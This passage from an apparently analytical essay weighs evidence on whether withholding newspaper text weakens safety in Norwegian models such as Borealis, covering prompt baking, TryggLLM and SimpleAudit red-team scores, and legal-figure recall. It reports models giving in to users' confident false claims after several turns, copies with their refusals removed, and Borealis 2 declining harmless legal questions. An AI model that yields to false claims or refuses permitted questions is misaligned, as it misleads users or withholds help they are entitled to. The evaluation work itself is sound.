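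The model card shows how much of the library's text comes from licensed newspapers, using word counts from before the library repeated any text.

| Language | All text | Licensed newspapers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bokmål | 24.3 billion words | 3.2 billion | 13.3% |
| Nynorsk | 1.1 billion | 318 million | 28.6% |
| Northern Sámi | 42 million | 24,000 | 0.06% |

If every newspaper in the agreement withdrew, the collection would lose more than a quarter of its Nynorsk but only about an eighth of its Bokmål. Some of the articles would remain in the web text that makes up most of the rest. The library repeated its Nynorsk text ten times in training, so it would have to repeat an even smaller set of texts or accept a smaller share of Nynorsk. The collection would lose almost no Northern Sámi, because the licensed newspapers contain hardly any.

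The formula from the Somali comparison gives a rough estimate of the effect on refusals. With Llama's steep slope, a 95% refusal rate for harmful requests would fall to 94.4% in Bokmål and 93.4% in Nynorsk. These small losses are probably overestimates, because that slope is almost certainly too steep and Gemma already knows a good deal of Norwegian before the library starts.

### Prompt baking

The May models got their safety step through prompt baking, which trains a model to behave as if a system prompt were always there. The library did this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. NbAiLab describes the goal as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In its usual form, the goal is

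minimise KL( p(y | s, x) ‖ p_A(y | x) )

where

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) ÷ q(y))

Here x is a request, y is a possible answer and s is the system prompt. The fine-tuned model with the prompt gives the probabilities p, and the same model with the adapter but no prompt gives p_A. The sum is over all possible answers, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time with the prompt and 50% of the time without it. If refusal and compliance are the only possible outcomes, the divergence is 0.37. If the adapter raises the refusal rate to 80%, the divergence falls to 0.04, and at 90% it reaches zero.

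The library did not use the adapter at full strength, because that would have harmed the model's other abilities. It added only a quarter of the change:

final weights = fine-tuned weights + 0.25 × adapter weights

The library chose 0.25 because it gave the best balance in its trials. The finished model probably follows the prompt less closely than one with the full adapter would, though a quarter of the change in weights does not necessarily produce a quarter of the change in behaviour.

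Prompt baking trains an adapter to imitate the model's own prompted answers, which avoids the work of collecting human-written Norwegian refusals. However, if a prompted Borealis misreads a request in Norwegian slang and helps with a fraud, the adapter learns to help with the fraud too. The method can therefore make a model apply its existing caution more consistently without improving its understanding of Norwegian.

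Most of that caution presumably comes from Google. NbAiLab estimates that the library's fine-tuning took about 0.015% as much computation as Google's training of the 27B Gemma 3. The model card omits the system prompt and the requests used for baking, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of harm the step covers.

### TryggLLM

*TryggLLM* tests the answers to unsafe requests more directly than the other Norwegian studies. For one part of the benchmark, two native speakers wrote prompts in Bokmål and two wrote prompts in Nynorsk. The other part pairs prompts with target answers, and each pair exists in both written standards.

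The researchers tested existing open Norwegian models and judged the answers by hand, which avoids the errors of automated judges. Between 18% and 48% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the model.

These results do not cover the safety-aligned Borealis models, which the library released ten days after the end of the conference where the researchers presented TryggLLM. Open Norwegian models available at the time often had no dedicated safety training. The Borealis previews had none, and Gulla and colleagues had not aligned any of the NorwAI models against toxic output. One would expect high rates of unsafe answers from such models, however much Norwegian text they had learned from.

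Opt-outs also do not easily explain the gap of 30 percentage points between the best and worst models, because developers of open Norwegian models draw on much of the same public text. They do, however, choose different base models and fine-tuning examples. The benchmark was not designed to separate these causes, and the gap alone does not show how the same models would do in English.

Comparing a model's answers to the parallel Bokmål and Nynorsk prompts could test the proposed chain much better than comparing English with Somali. Borealis 2's training collection has about 22 times as much Bokmål as Nynorsk before repetition. The two standards share an alphabet, a legal system and most of their grammar, and a model's safety training would be the same for both. If a model gave more unsafe answers in Nynorsk, the smaller amount of text would be a likely reason. If it did equally well in both,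 that would be reassuring for Nynorsk but not for Sámi, because a model can understand much of Nynorsk from its knowledge of Bokmål.

### Borealis compared with Gemma 3

Simula's tests use longer conversations. Its tool, SimpleAudit, gives three roles to three language models. The auditor plays a user who presses for an unsafe or incorrect answer, the target is the model under test, and the judge grades the conversation from 0, for dangerous behaviour, to 4, for a request handled appropriately. The score for N scenarios is

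score = 100 ÷ (4N) × (sum of the grades)

The critical rate is the share of scenarios graded 0. Simula reports it separately because an average can hide the worst failures. A model scores 50 whether it gets a 2 in every scenario or a 4 in half of them and a 0 in the rest, but its critical rate is zero in the first case and 50% in the second.

*When No Benchmark Exists* first checks that the scores respond to safety by comparing ordinary Qwen models with copies whose refusals other developers had removed. In every reliable set-up, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model had at least an 89% chance of scoring higher than a run of its altered copy. Refusals therefore affect the score. But the check used only eight scenarios and a drastic change, so it does not show that the tool would detect the small loss of refusals that an opt-out might cause.

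The choice of auditor and judge affects the scores too. The smallest judge rated 44% of the serious failures as minor or as no failure, compared with about 10% for the two larger local judges. A very strong auditor had the opposite effect, pushing all the safe models towards low scores and hiding the differences between them.

The researchers then compared Borealis and Gemma 3 at four sizes on all 36 Norwegian scenarios. They ran every scenario ten times, with five turns per conversation and a large Qwen model as both auditor and judge. Differences are in percentage points, and a negative difference in the critical rate favours Borealis.

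| Size | Borealis score | Gemma 3 score | Difference in score | Difference in critical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4.6 | 3.8 | +0.8 | −2.5 |
| 4B | 27.9 | 13.7 | +14.2 | −23.9 |
| 12B | 42.3 | 35.3 | +7.0 | −4.7 |
| 27B | 43.7 | 37.6 | +6.0 | −7.5 |

Borealis did better at every size, though the 1B difference could be due to chance. At 27B, scores varied by about 5 points from run to run, so a single run of each model could easily have put Gemma ahead. Averaging ten runs makes the 6-point lead more convincing. But every run used the same 36 scenarios, so the results do not show whether Borealis would also lead on a different set.

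The 27B Borealis led Gemma but still passed only 21.7% of the scenarios outright. Its critical rate was 15.3%, compared with 22.8% for Gemma. Model size made a larger difference than Norwegian training. Moving from the 4B to the 12B Gemma raised the score by 21.5 points, while the library's training raised the 4B score by 14.2.

### The weak results in the language category

The scenarios fall into four categories, and Borealis gained least in the one about language.

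| Size | Health care | Public sector | Safety and law | Language | Critical rate, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +2.5 | −0.2 | +1.9 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| 4B | +24.0 | +15.2 | +10.6 | +4.1 | −7.5 |
| 12B | +9.5 | +10.2 | +7.8 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| 27B | +8.2 | +8.2 | +5.0 | +1.6 | +3.8 |

In the language category, the average scores are nearly equal, and Borealis has a higher critical rate than Gemma at three of the four sizes. Simula notes in summary that Gemma did better on several Norwegian-language scenarios. The sample is small. The published differences are consistent with eight scenarios, or 80 conversations per model, so a critical rate 3.8 points higher would mean three more critical failures. The result is stronger evidence that Norwegian training brought no clear gain in this category than that it did harm.

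Surprisingly, Norwegian training helped least with language. If a better command of Norwegian were the main reason for the higher scores, one might expect language to improve too. The gains are largest in health care and the public sector, where a model can score well with knowledge of how Norwegian services work. Safety and law is probably the category closest to refusals, and Borealis gained 5 to 11 points there at the three larger sizes.

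The choice of base model may matter more than any of this. In a separate comparison with a different judge, Qwen3.5 27B averaged 60 on the Norwegian scenarios and Gemma 3 27B averaged 44. This 16-point gap is wider than the gap between Borealis and Gemma at the same size, though the judge was also a Qwen model and may have been biased towards Qwen.

The same comparison also used English scenarios. Qwen scored higher on these than on the Norwegian ones, by 45 points at 4B but only 24 at 27B, as one would expect if safe behaviour carried over across languages better in more capable models. But Gemma scored 10 to 22 points higher on the Norwegian scenarios. The English scenarios covered different situations, so neither gap measures the effect of language alone.

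### Did Simula test the unaligned previews?

The researchers almost certainly tested previews of the models, unless the library gave Simula early access to the finished versions. The paper appeared in early May 2026, before the library released the finished models on the 26th. It refers to the models it tested as "Borealis Instruct", and the previews have "Instruct" in their names while the finished models do not. The example code in Simula's *SimpleAudit* also uses the 4B preview.

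If so, Borealis beat Gemma without prompt baking or any text from the newspaper agreement. The gains would have to come from the library's ordinary Norwegian fine-tuning, which would show that a developer can improve a model's behaviour in Norwegian settings without the text that publishers might withhold. This would count against the proposed link between opt-outs and weaker safety, at least for the behaviour SimpleAudit measures. It would also mean that the 15.3% critical rate comes from an unfinished model and should not be used to judge the May release.

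An earlier Simula comparison of five models, including Borealis 4B, fits the chain even less well. Models that ranked higher on standard benchmarks tended to have worse safety results, the opposite of what the chain predicts, and some small models with high scores for language understanding had the most critical failures. But the five models came from different developers with different safety training, which could easily outweigh any benefit of understanding Norwegian. The comparison shows that a good command of the language is not enough to make a model safe, though it may still help.

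### False claims under pressure

Simula tested 21 models for a report it launched on 11 August 2026. According to Simula's *State of AI in Norway*, 15 of them were Borealis models built on Gemma 3. The library had released only ten finished models of that kind, so the other five were presumably previews. Four of the six tests seem to match the categories above, and the other two measure whether a model resists a user who confidently insists on something false.

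The largest gain over Gemma on health scenarios was 22.8 points, close to the 24.0 points that the 4B model, almost certainly a preview version, gained in the May paper. The set-ups may differ, but nothing in these figures suggests that prompt baking or the newspaper tasks improved the health results much further.

The two largest Borealis models scored 3.5 to 5.1 points lower than Gemma on confident false claims. SimpleAudit includes scenarios like this, such as a user asking for the right dose of antibiotics for a viral infection. A good answer explains that antibiotics don't work on viruses instead of naming a dose. In the hardest medical cases, 85 to 92% of the answers were critical failures, and every model tested had this weakness.

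Michael Riegler, who led the work, suspects that fine-tuning on Norwegian instructions makes a model more fluent but also more accommodating. Simula has not yet tested this. If he is right, the training that improved answers about Norwegian health care also made the larger models easier to talk into a mistake. Withholding some of the training text might then not make a model less safe in every respect.

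Resisting a false claim is a different skill from refusing a harmful request. A user who asks for an antibiotic dose means no harm, and the model needs to correct the user rather than decline to help. A model might do this badly and still refuse to explain how to build a bomb. But both kinds of test show the value of testing over several turns. Simula found that models often gave a correct answer at first but abandoned it when the user kept insisting, so a test that asks each question once can make a model look safer than it is.

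SimpleAudit includes a Norwegian test set for refusals, with 47 difficult questions of the kind young people ask. A model should refuse 16 of them and give guidance on the other 31. Results for Borealis on this set would be better evidence about the proposed chain than the health scores are.

Simula also recommends safeguards outside the model. A public service can have its chatbot look up rules in Lovdata, Norway's database of laws, and health advice on the public website Helsenorge. The service can also program the chatbot to direct emergencies to 113, the Norwegian ambulance number, and to filter every message. None of these measures depends on newspaper archives, so they could make up for some of the local knowledge that a model loses through opt-outs.

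### Knowledge of Norwegian rules

CAISS, the Simula centre behind the August tests, has also published a separate audit, *Auditing the Borealis Norwegian Language Models*. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model*, quotes a passage from the June version that attributes part of Borealis's advantage to remembered Norwegian rules and thresholds, which helps explain the high scores. The judge rewards a model for confidently recalling such a rule, but the same answer becomes a failure once the rule changes, so a ranking of models can go out of date even if the models stay the same.

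This supports the view that SimpleAudit scores partly measure local knowledge, which newspapers could help to supply.

Nicolaysen tested whether Borealis 2 gives outdated figures from Norwegian law more often than Gemma 4, the model it comes from. He published his hypotheses and analysis plan before running the models. The main comparison used 503 questions about numbers in laws and regulations, all with answers that had taken effect by 1 January 2025.

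| Type of answer | Borealis 2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 14 | 23 |
| Outdated | 25 | 26 |
| Wrong in another way | 405 | 419 |
| Declined to answer | 49 | 9 |
| Unusable for other reasons | 10 | 26 |

The two models gave outdated answers about equally often. Of the 411 questions to which both gave a usable answer, Borealis 2 alone gave an outdated answer to 10 and Gemma 4 alone to 11. Both models were nearly always wrong, so figures either gives from memory would be a poor basis for legal advice.

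Borealis 2 was trained on 3.5 billion words of licensed newspapers but gave fewer correct figures than Gemma 4, though the difference was not significant once Nicolaysen corrected for the number of comparisons. He stresses that the test cannot isolate the effect of newspapers, because the library changed many other things. Still, the test found no sign that newspaper text helps a model recall exact legal figures. Broader knowledge, such as which agency handles a complaint, may be easier to learn from news.

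Borealis 2 also declined to answer far more often. This was sensible, since it would almost certainly have got the figure wrong, though a test of over-refusal would count it as a fault because the questions were harmless. These refusals don't show how the model responds to requests for help making a weapon.

### Full and open versions as an opt-out experiment

The May release contains the nearest thing to an opt-out experiment with finished Norwegian models. The National Library of Norway made a full version and an open version of each model size. It says the two versions' fine-tuning collections differ only by about 10,000 tasks made from licensed newspapers. The open version therefore resembles what the library would have built if every publisher had withheld its text from that release.

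The library reports that the full models do slightly better on some metrics and calls this encouraging. It expects larger differences once it pretrains models on the newspapers. It also lists safety under red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) among the strengths of the 12B and 27B models, but does not connect this to the newspaper tasks. The two public benchmarks it used do not test safety, so the safety results must come from its own test suite, which it has not yet described in a paper.

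Simula probably tested both versions in August, since it would be hard to find 15 models based on Gemma 3 without including these two, but its summary does not list their scores separately. No outside study seems to have compared how often the two versions refuse harmful requests.

Nicolaysen made the only direct comparison found so far, using the 4B models and the same legal questions. On the 411 questions to which both gave a usable answer, the two versions never differed in whether the answer was outdated. But both models kept repeating themselves. Across 916 questions, the full version gave only 264 different answers and the open version only 41. We can't tell from such repetitive answers whether the newspaper tasks changed what the models knew. Nicolaysen treats the comparison as uninformative, and adds that the rest of the two models' training may not have been identical.

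Better tests of the two versions would still show little about how opt-outs affect refusals, because the 10,000 headline and opening-paragraph tasks contain no harmful requests or refusals. The tasks may improve a model's news style, but they don't train it to recognise dangerous questions.

The amount of text is also tiny compared with an archive. When the library fine-tuned Borealis 2, it trained the model to predict only the answers, not the user's request. If it did the same in May, the full models learned to write the headlines and opening paragraphs but not the articles. At an assumed average of 40 words per answer, that is 400,000 words, or about one nine-thousandth of the newspaper text in Borealis 2. Leaving out so little can hardly change a model's command of Norwegian, which is the first step in the proposed chain.

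Both versions also inherit the same refusals from Gemma 3 and go through the same kind of prompt baking, so equal refusal rates would not show that withholding whole archives is harmless. If the open version refused slightly less often, the cause could be a chance difference between two training runs. The library would have to train each version several times to tell whether such a difference was due to chance.

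A convincing test would need many more requests than the Norwegian studies have used. By the usual statistical standards, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 95% to 94% would require about 8,000 harmful requests per model version. Comparing the versions request by request could reduce that number, but probably not to anywhere near Simula's 36 scenarios.
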